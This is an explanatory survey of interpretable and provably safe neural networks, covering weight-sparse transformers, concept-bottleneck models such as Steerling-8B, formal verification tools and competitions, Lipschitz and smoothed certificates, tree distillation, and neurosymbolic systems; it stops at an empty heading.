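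A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the simplest way to find these probabilities is to count. Suppose "keys on the" appears 400 times in a collection of text, and "table" follows it 120 times. A counting model then gives "table" a probability of 30% after those words. If it has never seen a sequence, it uses a shorter one, such as "on the". Anyone can check a prediction by looking up the counts and the sentences they came from.

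Counting fails because long sequences rarely repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five words, so the model has to rely on short sequences and loses the earlier context. In "The keys that she left on the kitchen table were", the verb depends on a word eight places back. A model that counts five-word sequences uses only "on the kitchen table" and would probably give "was" a higher probability than "were".

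Researchers often measure language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. On a standard benchmark of about a billion words of news text, a good five-word counting model had a perplexity of about 68. Researchers at Google reported in 2016 that a neural network had lowered this to 30, and neural networks have improved a great deal since. Counting models also can't follow instructions or answer questions, so they aren't performance-competitive in Hubinger's sense.

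Tables of pair frequencies can still be useful as a component. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) added one to small neural networks they trained at OpenAI. These networks use 2,048 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. It improved the predictions, and the rest of the network no longer had to memorise common pairs.

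### A network with few connections

Modern language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update the lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from other tokens, and then nodes called neurons process each token's list separately. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron connects to every number in the list, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than its lists have numbers, so it spreads each concept over many numbers and the concepts overlap.

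Gao and colleagues discouraged language models from spreading a concept across many neurons by forcing most weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. After each training update, their program kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. It kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest networks.

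They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as much of the network as it could, by fixing nodes at their average values, while the remaining part, called a circuit, still gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with the same overall loss.

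The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The network then outputs the matching mark.

A second circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the whole text, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. A long list dilutes the average, which should make the network miss the nesting. When Gao and colleagues lengthened the lists, the network made this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability. The researchers' correct prediction is good evidence that the circuit describes the real calculation.

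The evidence covers simple cases. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, which took about a day each. On harder tasks the networks still spread concepts over several nodes. The circuits also don't fully pass the strictest test of whether an explanation matches a network. In that test, researchers replace supposedly irrelevant values with random ones from other texts instead of with averages.

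*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually. It also counts the zero weights as trivially interpretable, but these make up nearly all of a very sparse network, so the result for non-zero weights is the informative one.

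Gao and colleagues measured a trade-off between interpretability and performance, whereas DARPA's chart was notional. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. However, the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

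Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered weights don't form the solid blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best dense models.

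The researchers suggest using sparse networks to study dense ones instead. In an early test, they trained a sparse network along with "bridges" that translate between its internal values and those of a dense network. When they changed the value representing the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output the other mark. The sparse network still provides only a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, but researchers can test that explanation by intervening in the dense network.

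### Few active features at a time

Another way to reduce overlap is to keep all the weights and limit what the neurons receive. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) does this in a network called the ParityTransformer. Before the neurons in each layer process a token, the network rewrites the token's list as a sum of a few features from a large fixed dictionary. The neurons receive only this sum, so they can't use anything missing from it.

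A sparse autoencoder, a common post-hoc method, learns a similar dictionary for a network that is already trained. But it may find features that the network doesn't use. Mack and colleagues cite a study in which a language model judged how easy autoencoders' features were to describe. Autoencoders scored nearly as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

Storing a learned dictionary for every layer would increase a network with 1.3 billion parameters to at least 4.5 billion. The ParityTransformer avoids this by calculating each feature from its number in the dictionary, written in binary. Each entry in the feature's list is positive if a chosen set of the binary digits contains an even number of ones, and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 13, for example, is 1101 in binary. An entry based on the first two digits is positive because both are ones, while an entry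 based on the first and third is negative because only one of them is.

Parity is very hard for a decision tree, but a chip can calculate it in almost no time. Mack and colleagues prove that any two features calculated this way overlap very little, by at most about 0.04 for lists of 2,048 numbers, on a scale where identical features score 1. The features in the dictionary have no assigned meanings, so people still have to work out what each one represents after training.

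The researchers then compared ParityTransformers with dense networks of the same size that had reached about the same loss:

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, dense | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Ratio of total training time | 13.8 | 8.2 |

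Mack and colleagues report that the larger network needs 8 to 14 times the compute, but their figures imply about 8 times for the larger network and 14 times for the smaller one. A version of the smaller network with a deeper dictionary took 2.06 times as long per token, or about 19 times as long in total. The compute multiple may fall as networks grow, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

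The dense networks also stopped training very early, after three billion tokens, or little more than two per parameter. Developers usually train for much longer. The comparison therefore shows how soon a dense network catches up with a ParityTransformer, but not what it would take for a ParityTransformer to match a fully trained dense network. Both of the larger networks were weak. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing which of four endings fits a passage, the ParityTransformer got 38.5% right and the dense network 37.0%, where guessing would give 25%.

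The features seem useful for controlling the network. In three tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name, the researchers changed the network's answers by editing fewer features than they needed with a sparse autoencoder. However, the ParityTransformer's features were harder for a language model to describe than those of autoencoders. The restriction also doesn't cover attention. When the researchers applied it there too, the loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret.

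### Naming the concepts first

Neither of these designs gives its features names. Concept bottlenecks do, but earlier ones for text mostly covered narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies concept bottlenecks to general text in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs.

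To build a list of concepts, the team first used a language model to tag 44 million short pieces of text. A program then grouped the tags, about 500 million in all, into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens, with the concepts in each piece.

In a pilot study, people looked at the words typical of a concept and rated possible names for it from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and similar but wrong names 2.72. The machine's names are therefore mostly sensible. But a machine also labelled the training text, so Steerling detects a concept "correctly" when it agrees with another model.

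An ordinary transformer uses its final list of numbers, h, to score every possible token. Steerling replaces h with a sum of three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The network multiplies each concept's list of numbers by an activation between 0 and 1, then adds up the results. The unnamed concepts outnumber the 33,000 named ones and cover what the named ones miss. The residual is the part of h that the concepts don't account for. A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus one for the residual.

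Here is an example with made-up numbers. The text so far is "The striker scored and the crowd", and the candidate is "cheered":

| Part | Activation | Effect on "cheered" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Celebration | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Legal writing | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| All unnamed concepts | | | 2.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |

The total score for "cheered" is 6.0. If "sighed" scores 4.0, "cheered" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Without the concept of celebration, "cheered" would score 4.5 and be only about 1.6 times as likely as "sighed", assuming that celebration doesn't affect the score of "sighed".

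Training adds three penalties to make the network use this layer properly. One pushes the named concepts to match the labels, another pushes the unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two. Training also randomly drops the residual so that the network can't rely on it.

At first, the program replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones at every step, then less often as the predictions improve. This limits leakage, which let concept models for birds pass extra information through their concept scores.

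Steerling also learns by filling in hidden tokens in short blocks, while most language models learn by predicting the next token. Madsen and colleagues chose this method, called masked diffusion, partly to make another kind of explanation more reliable, one that measures how much a word in the prompt mattered. They compare the word with the symbol that hides words in training. An ordinary language model isn't trained with such a symbol, so its response to a missing word may be meaningless.

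Users can also steer the model without retraining it, by adding or subtracting a concept's list of numbers during its calculation. Simple subtraction had odd side effects. For example, suppressing a concept for academic and commercial publishing made the model more likely to output unrelated words such as "breakpoints", so the team changed the method to lower only the scores of words that the concept normally raises.

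### What the concept layer leaves unread

The concept layer is the model's last step, and its activations come from a deep transformer that remains a black box. A reader can see that "football" added 1.8 to a score, but not how the transformer computed that concept's activation. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Steering also acts partly on the opaque layers, so the exact sum of concept contributions doesn't predict all of steering's effects.

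Concepts that describe topics probably don't explain reasoning well. Suppose the model correctly continues "17 × 23 =" with 391. An arithmetic concept could explain why the next token is a number, but it would also raise the scores of many wrong numbers. The contributions that favor 391 over other numbers would have to come from unnamed concepts or the residual. By contrast, the bracket circuit in the weight-sparse network shows the steps that lead to the answer.

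In the base model, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to its predictions, and the residual accounts for the rest. The 87.6% figure doesn't show how much comes from concepts that people can read. In the example above, the named and unnamed concepts would together account for 90%, but the named concepts supply only 3.2 of the 6.0 points.

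The named concepts may also still carry information that their names don't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still be exact, but the label would mislead the reader. An outside group could test for this much as Saralajew and colleagues did with birds.

### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of compute. One kind predicts the next token and the other uses masked diffusion. At each of four levels of compute they tried four to six sizes of model, estimated the best size, and fitted the lowest loss with the formula

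loss = a × compute^α.

The exponent α is negative, and a more negative value means that the loss falls faster. They also fitted a second formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited compute:

| Model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Remaining loss without concepts | Remaining loss with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Masked diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

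For next-token models, a thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 34% without the concept layer and by 38% with it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small overhead that doesn't grow with scale.

According to Madsen and colleagues, the curve for the models with concepts looks steeper because the smallest ones have a handicap that shrinks as models grow. The list of concepts is the same size for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million but only 4% in one with 8 billion. This explanation is more likely than the literal reading of these fits, which is that the models with concepts would eventually become better than the ordinary ones.

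The fits therefore mostly describe the disappearance of this overhead. They provide little evidence about any penalty that might remain in a very large model, such as lower accuracy from forcing predictions through concepts. The 90% intervals for the remaining loss are also wide, running from about 0.14 to 2.47 for masked diffusion with concepts and from 1.95 to 2.84 without them. The data support a weaker claim, that the penalty showed no sign of growing over the range tested.

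The team also used the small models to predict that Steerling's loss would be 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the right tokens about 10% less probability than expected. The forecast was fairly good, but it covers only the model with concepts. To measure how much the concepts worsen the loss at full size, the team would need an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data in the same way.

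The comparison also leaves out any disadvantage of using masked diffusion instead of next-token prediction. Madsen and colleagues chose masked diffusion partly for interpretability, but they measure loss differently for the two kinds of model, so the figures can't be compared.

They report that the models became more interpretable on four measures as compute increased. One is the share of each prediction that comes from concepts, and another is a language model's rating of how well each concept's name matches the tokens it promotes. Steerling scored slightly below the forecast on both, at 87.6% instead of the predicted 91.5% and 3.77 out of 5 instead of 3.87. The trend is encouraging, but compute explains only about half to three-quarters of the variation between models.

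### Steerling beside other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Version | Steerling-8B average | Range of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 |

Steerling's base model beats the weakest of its peers and is about 16 points behind the strongest. Madsen and colleagues describe it as within roughly 10% of the peers' average. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, is about 22 points behind the strongest. Some of the gap must come from the difference in compute, but the comparison can't show how much because the models also differ in data and training methods. Guide Labs, which built Steerling, measured these results itself.

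All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Steerling used about 7.6 × 10²² operations for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as many as Steerling's. The leading developers passed that level long ago. Claims about an interpretable frontier model therefore depend on trends continuing far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

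If the measured compute overheads did carry over, matching a dense model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a ParityTransformer and between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ for a weight-sparse network. A concept layer like Steerling's might add very little compute, but it would leave most of the model's calculation uninterpreted.

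## What does it cost to make a neural network provably safe?

A tool that has a neural network's weights can sometimes prove that the network never gives a forbidden output, even if nobody understands how the network works. To get such a proof, developers accept lower accuracy, long computing times and much smaller networks than the ones companies deploy.

### The problem and why it is hard

A specification for a neural network f consists of a region X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. The network satisfies it if

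f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

For the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, X might be a range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and Y would be any advice except "clear of conflict". Nobody can write such a specification for "this photograph shows a cat". For images, researchers therefore mostly prove robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance ε of a given one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robust answer can still be wrong. For example, a network that labels a photograph of a cat as a dog may provably give the same wrong label to every picture within ε of it.

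Checking a network would be easy if it only computed weighted sums, but the two cases of each ReLU node let it express logic. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c", because it is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode logical formulas in a similar way. A tool that could quickly check every ReLU network could also quickly solve every such formula, so verification is at least as hard as any other NP-complete problem.

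In the 2017 results, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the 45 collision-avoidance networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

### Bounds and branching

Most tools avoid trying every combination of the nodes' cases by calculating limits on each node's value. If a is between 0 and 1, and b is between 1 and 2, then 2a − 3b is at least 2×0 − 3×2 = −6 and at most 2×1 − 3×1 = −1. A ReLU node that receives this sum always returns zero in this region, so the tool can ignore the case where the node returns its input unchanged.

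These limits are called interval bounds, and a small network from Katz and colleagues shows where they fall short. It has one input, x, and two ReLU nodes, and it outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the specification requires the output to be at most 1.5.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
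| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Over the whole range, interval bounds prove only that the output is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two nodes are never both 1 for the same x, but interval bounds don't account for this. In a deep network, each layer's overestimates feed into the next layer and usually grow.

Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately, much as RiskSLIM does when searching for the best points score. After one split at zero, the output is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the specification. If a bound is still too loose, the tool splits again. When a network has thousands of inputs, tools usually split on whether a node is on or off instead. Katz and colleagues found that fixing about 10% of the nodes often settled the rest.

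The tool needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. Linear bound propagation bounds each node's value with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the tool proves the specification without splitting.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics chip. It won the annual verification competition in 2026 and in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, α,β-CROWN and two other tools settled all 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks, each within the 116-second limit.

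### What a guarantee costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a network gets right and for which a tool has proved robustness. It is usually close to zero for ordinary image networks, because tiny changes to a picture can fool them. Researchers therefore train networks specifically for certification, for example by including in the training loss the worst error that interval bounds allow.

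Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories. A limit of 2/255 means each brightness value in the picture may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Dataset and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
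| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Good networks without any guarantee classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network trained to have a guarantee against changes of up to 8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, which are hard to see, classifies 57% correctly, and for only about a third of the images is there a proof that such changes won't alter its correct answer.

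Part of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy comes from the verification tools. A wider version of the first network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If the networks were robust on all of those pictures, the wider one would reach about 75% and the narrower one about 73%, so we can't tell which is more robust.

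### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Suppose the score of the winning category is ahead of the next one by m. Then the answer can't change within a distance of

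m / (L × √2).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the top score leads the next by 0.6, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of 0.42, or 108/255. Someone could change a single brightness value by 108 levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2 levels each, without changing the answer. Computing the certificate takes only one run of the network.

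Brau and colleagues show why the lead alone doesn't prove that a network is safe. On one CIFAR-10 picture, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant was certified to keep its lead within a distance of 0.24.

These networks are also much less accurate than ordinary ones. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares several on certified accuracy at a distance of 108/255. AOL, with 136 million parameters, gets 71.6% of CIFAR-10 right and certifies 49.0%. On TinyImageNet, BRONet gets 41.2% right and certifies 12.1%. *LipNeXt*'s own networks did better than the earlier ones on every measure except certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that distance, where none beat AOL's 49.0%.

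More data and compute help, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement showing that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Robustness without a proof also takes a lot of computation. The best CIFAR-10 network is 74% accurate under attack, and training it took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ operations. Its developers estimated that reaching the limit of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, 100,000 times the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

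### Statistical guarantees

The certificates above are deterministic, meaning that they hold for certain if the program has no errors. Randomized smoothing gives a statistical certificate instead. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the next one, the answer can't change within a distance of

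(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The program estimates the two probabilities from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Running the network on more copies can reduce that chance.

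Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks far too large for the other methods. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs within a distance of 0.5, using a smoothed network with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified figure to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before passing the picture to a large pretrained classifier.

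This loss is much smaller than that of the deterministic methods on easier datasets. But a distance of 0.5 is tiny for a picture with 150,528 brightness values. A change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by only a third of a brightness level. Cohen and colleagues also used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which would be far too slow for a car that has to recognise a pedestrian.

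### How large a network can tools check?

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its main track. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because it also matters how many inputs can vary:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
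| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the questions about image generators, which have few inputs, but 80% of those about the much smaller CIFAR-100 classifiers. The tool's own developers proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark and left out the pictures that a simpler method could verify, so the tool would do better on a random sample. Overall, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

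VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but only 18 of the questions concern it, and some of those allow only one pixel to change. The VGG-16 benchmark dates from 2022 and was also part of the 2025 competition. An 8-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, is 58 times as large as VGG-16 and about 100,000 times as large as the CIFAR-10 transformers.

Even small transformers are hard to make provably safe. The ones in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Brau and colleagues explain that attention multiplies one part of the input by another, so no fixed Lipschitz constant limits how quickly its output can change. They know of no transformer with built-in certificates at distances comparable to those of other image networks.

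The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by checking only the last step. A language model turns a sentence, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot, into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLU nodes uses them to classify the sentence. The tools prove that the small network gives the right answer for every set of 30 numbers in a box-shaped region, but they prove nothing about the language model. A new wording of the question could produce numbers outside that region.

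The tools can also be wrong. In 2026, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified as safe 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance where attacks could change the network's answers. One cause of such errors is that the theorems apply to exact numbers, while computers round them.

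However, building a competitive tool now takes less work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner.

### Models that are easier to check

A single decision tree is easy to verify because each leaf covers a simple box of inputs, such as "distance under 2 km and closing speed above 100 m/s". To prove that a tree never advises "clear of conflict" at under 1 km, a program checks that no leaf with that advice has a box that includes distances under 1 km. A tree with a million leaves needs at most a million such checks, although it is too large for a person to read.

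Additive models are just as easy to verify if they have no pairwise terms. The highest possible score is then the sum of each curve's highest point. Interval bounds are exact because each feature appears only once.

This advantage disappears when a model combines many trees, because a verification tool may have to consider combinations of leaves. A forest of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or 2³⁰⁰, the same number as for a collision-avoidance network. The boosted trees that beat additive models on tabular data are therefore hard to verify as well as to read.

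Trees can also replace neural networks that control something, such as a robot or a player in a video game. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to copy a network. VIPER trains the first tree on examples of what the network does. It then runs the tree and records the situations the tree reaches and what the network would have done in each. This matters because a tree that makes small mistakes ends up in situations that the network never encounters. VIPER adds the new examples to the training data, trains a new tree, and repeats the process, keeping the best tree at the end.

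VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake does more harm. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes the weight as the value of the situation under the network's policy minus the value of the worst action there. If a car's expected future reward on an empty road is 10, and its worst action would still bring 9, the weight is 1. If the expected reward near a cliff is also 10, but the worst action would bring −90, the weight is 100. The tree can then use its limited number of questions for driving near the cliff.

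Bastani and colleagues reported that their decision trees performed as well as the original networks on a version of the video game Pong, a simplified Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart. They also proved that their tree for the simplified game never loses.

Distillation does not always work this well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the tree performs poorly when no tree can closely approximate the network, which is likely if the controller has to combine many inputs. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size, so some of the loss comes from VIPER's greedy algorithm for building them. VIPER's trees can also grow very large. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through the deep ones by hand, so they may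 be verifiable without being interpretable in Lipton's sense.

In the Pong test, the tree received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the pixels on the screen. Many readable controllers for video games rely on a separate neural network to find the objects in the picture. A proof about the tree holds only if that network locates them correctly.

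## Have neurosymbolic systems outperformed end-to-end neural networks?

Neurosymbolic systems have beaten end-to-end neural networks in several well-known comparisons, but in some of them the networks later caught up. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, search or logic. A simple example is a readable game controller that relies on a neural network to find the ball on the screen. An end-to-end network instead learns every step from input to output.

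### Ways to connect the parts

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a widely used classification in a 2020 lecture. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts five categories in the lecture, while later accounts such as *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) list six:

| Type | How the parts connect | Example | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network receives symbols and returns symbols | A language model that translates a sentence | Everything between input and output |
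| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, which searches through moves in Go | How the network judges moves and positions |
| 3 | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a program reasons about them | NS-VQA, which answers questions about pictures | How the network recognises objects |
| 4 | Symbolic rules shape a network's training | A network that learns to solve integrals from computer-generated examples | The whole trained network |
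| 5 | Logical rules become part of the training loss | Logic Tensor Networks | The whole trained network |
| 6 | A network reasons symbolically inside itself | None yet, according to Kautz | Depends on the design |

*Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) says that counting ordinary deep learning as type 1 may be a stretch. Type 5 is also close to ordinary training, but it adds logical rules to the loss. If the rule is "every cat is an animal" and the network gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "animal", the loss goes up, so training pushes the scores toward satisfying the rule. This doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the rule on a new picture.

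Most claims that neurosymbolic systems outperform end-to-end networks come from two designs, AlphaGo and NS-VQA. Each has a separate symbolic part that a person can read while the system runs.

### Questions about pictures

The CLEVR test pairs computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions that a program produced from 90 templates. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced NS-VQA, a system for this test. One set of networks turns the picture into a table with each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Another network turns the question into a short program. For "How many red cubes are left of the large cylinder?", the program would find the large cylinder, select everything to its left, keep the red cubes and count them. Ordinary Python code then runs these steps on the table.

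NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 98.9% for MAC, the best end-to-end network in the comparison, and 92.6% for people. It needed 4,000 annotated pictures, only 270 questions paired with their correct programs, and many more questions paired only with their answers, whereas some other systems had trained on 700,000 programs. A person could also see how NS-VQA reached an answer, whereas IEP, an earlier system that ran its programs with neural networks, often got the right answer from a wrong program.

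The lead did not last. *A Concept-Centric Approach to Multi-Modality Learning* (2024) lists MDETR, an end-to-end network from 2021, at 99.7%. *MDETR* (2021) describes its method as something of a compromise, because it learns to detect the objects that the reasoning steps need but doesn't learn from the programs.

NS-VQA also had a weakness in its vision network, the part that people could not interpret. In one test, the training pictures contained cubes in four colours and cylinders in four others, and the test pictures swapped the colours. The vision network had learned to tell shapes by colour, so NS-VQA's accuracy fell to 63.9%, below the 78.8% of an end-to-end network called FiLM. Because NS-VQA's parts were separate, the fault was easy to find, and Yi and colleagues fixed it by retraining only the shape recogniser on grey pictures, which raised accuracy to 98.4%.

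Real photographs are harder, because nobody can list in advance every object and relation that a question might mention. *MDETR* reports that program-based methods tend to do best on CLEVR but don't generalise beyond synthetic data. On GQA, a test with real photographs, it reports scores of 60.8% for a method trained with programs, 62.5% for MDETR and 64.7% for VinVL, a network pretrained on 5.65 million images. A system that reasons over an explicit graph of the scene's objects scored 63.2%, so structure still helped a little. The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) concludes that large pretrained networks now dominate on such photographs, though it notes that some of them had seen GQA's training questions.

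Newer hybrids include a large pretrained network. *NePTune* (2025) adds program-like reasoning to a vision-language model, a network that handles both pictures and text. Without training on CLEVR, the model alone was right 90.25% of the time, and NePTune raised this to 92.65%. The comparison is fair because both use the same network. ViperGPT, an older hybrid, scored 36.05% on the same test, so a symbolic part can also greatly reduce accuracy.

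### Chess: learned judgement inside an exact search

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no neural network. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula of about 8,000 features that people had chosen, such as the safety of the king.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the formula that conventional chess programs used to evaluate positions with a neural network that learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero still won a later 1,000-game match between them, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* places AlphaZero in the same class as AlphaGo, because a symbolic search calls the network.

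Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by putting a small neural network inside their own fast search. The new version won at least ten times as many game pairs against the previous one as it lost. By 2024 they had removed the hand-written formula entirely.

Game-playing programs still use search. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a Go rating of 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind later trained a chess network with 270 million parameters to play without search. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 on an online chess site but remained well below the best engines. It was also trained on positions that Stockfish had scored by searching.

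Hybrids have stayed ahead in chess, but they are less interpretable than Deep Blue was. An analyst can follow the moves that Stockfish searched and check that they are legal, but the scores it gives to final positions now come from a neural network's weights instead of a formula with named terms.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

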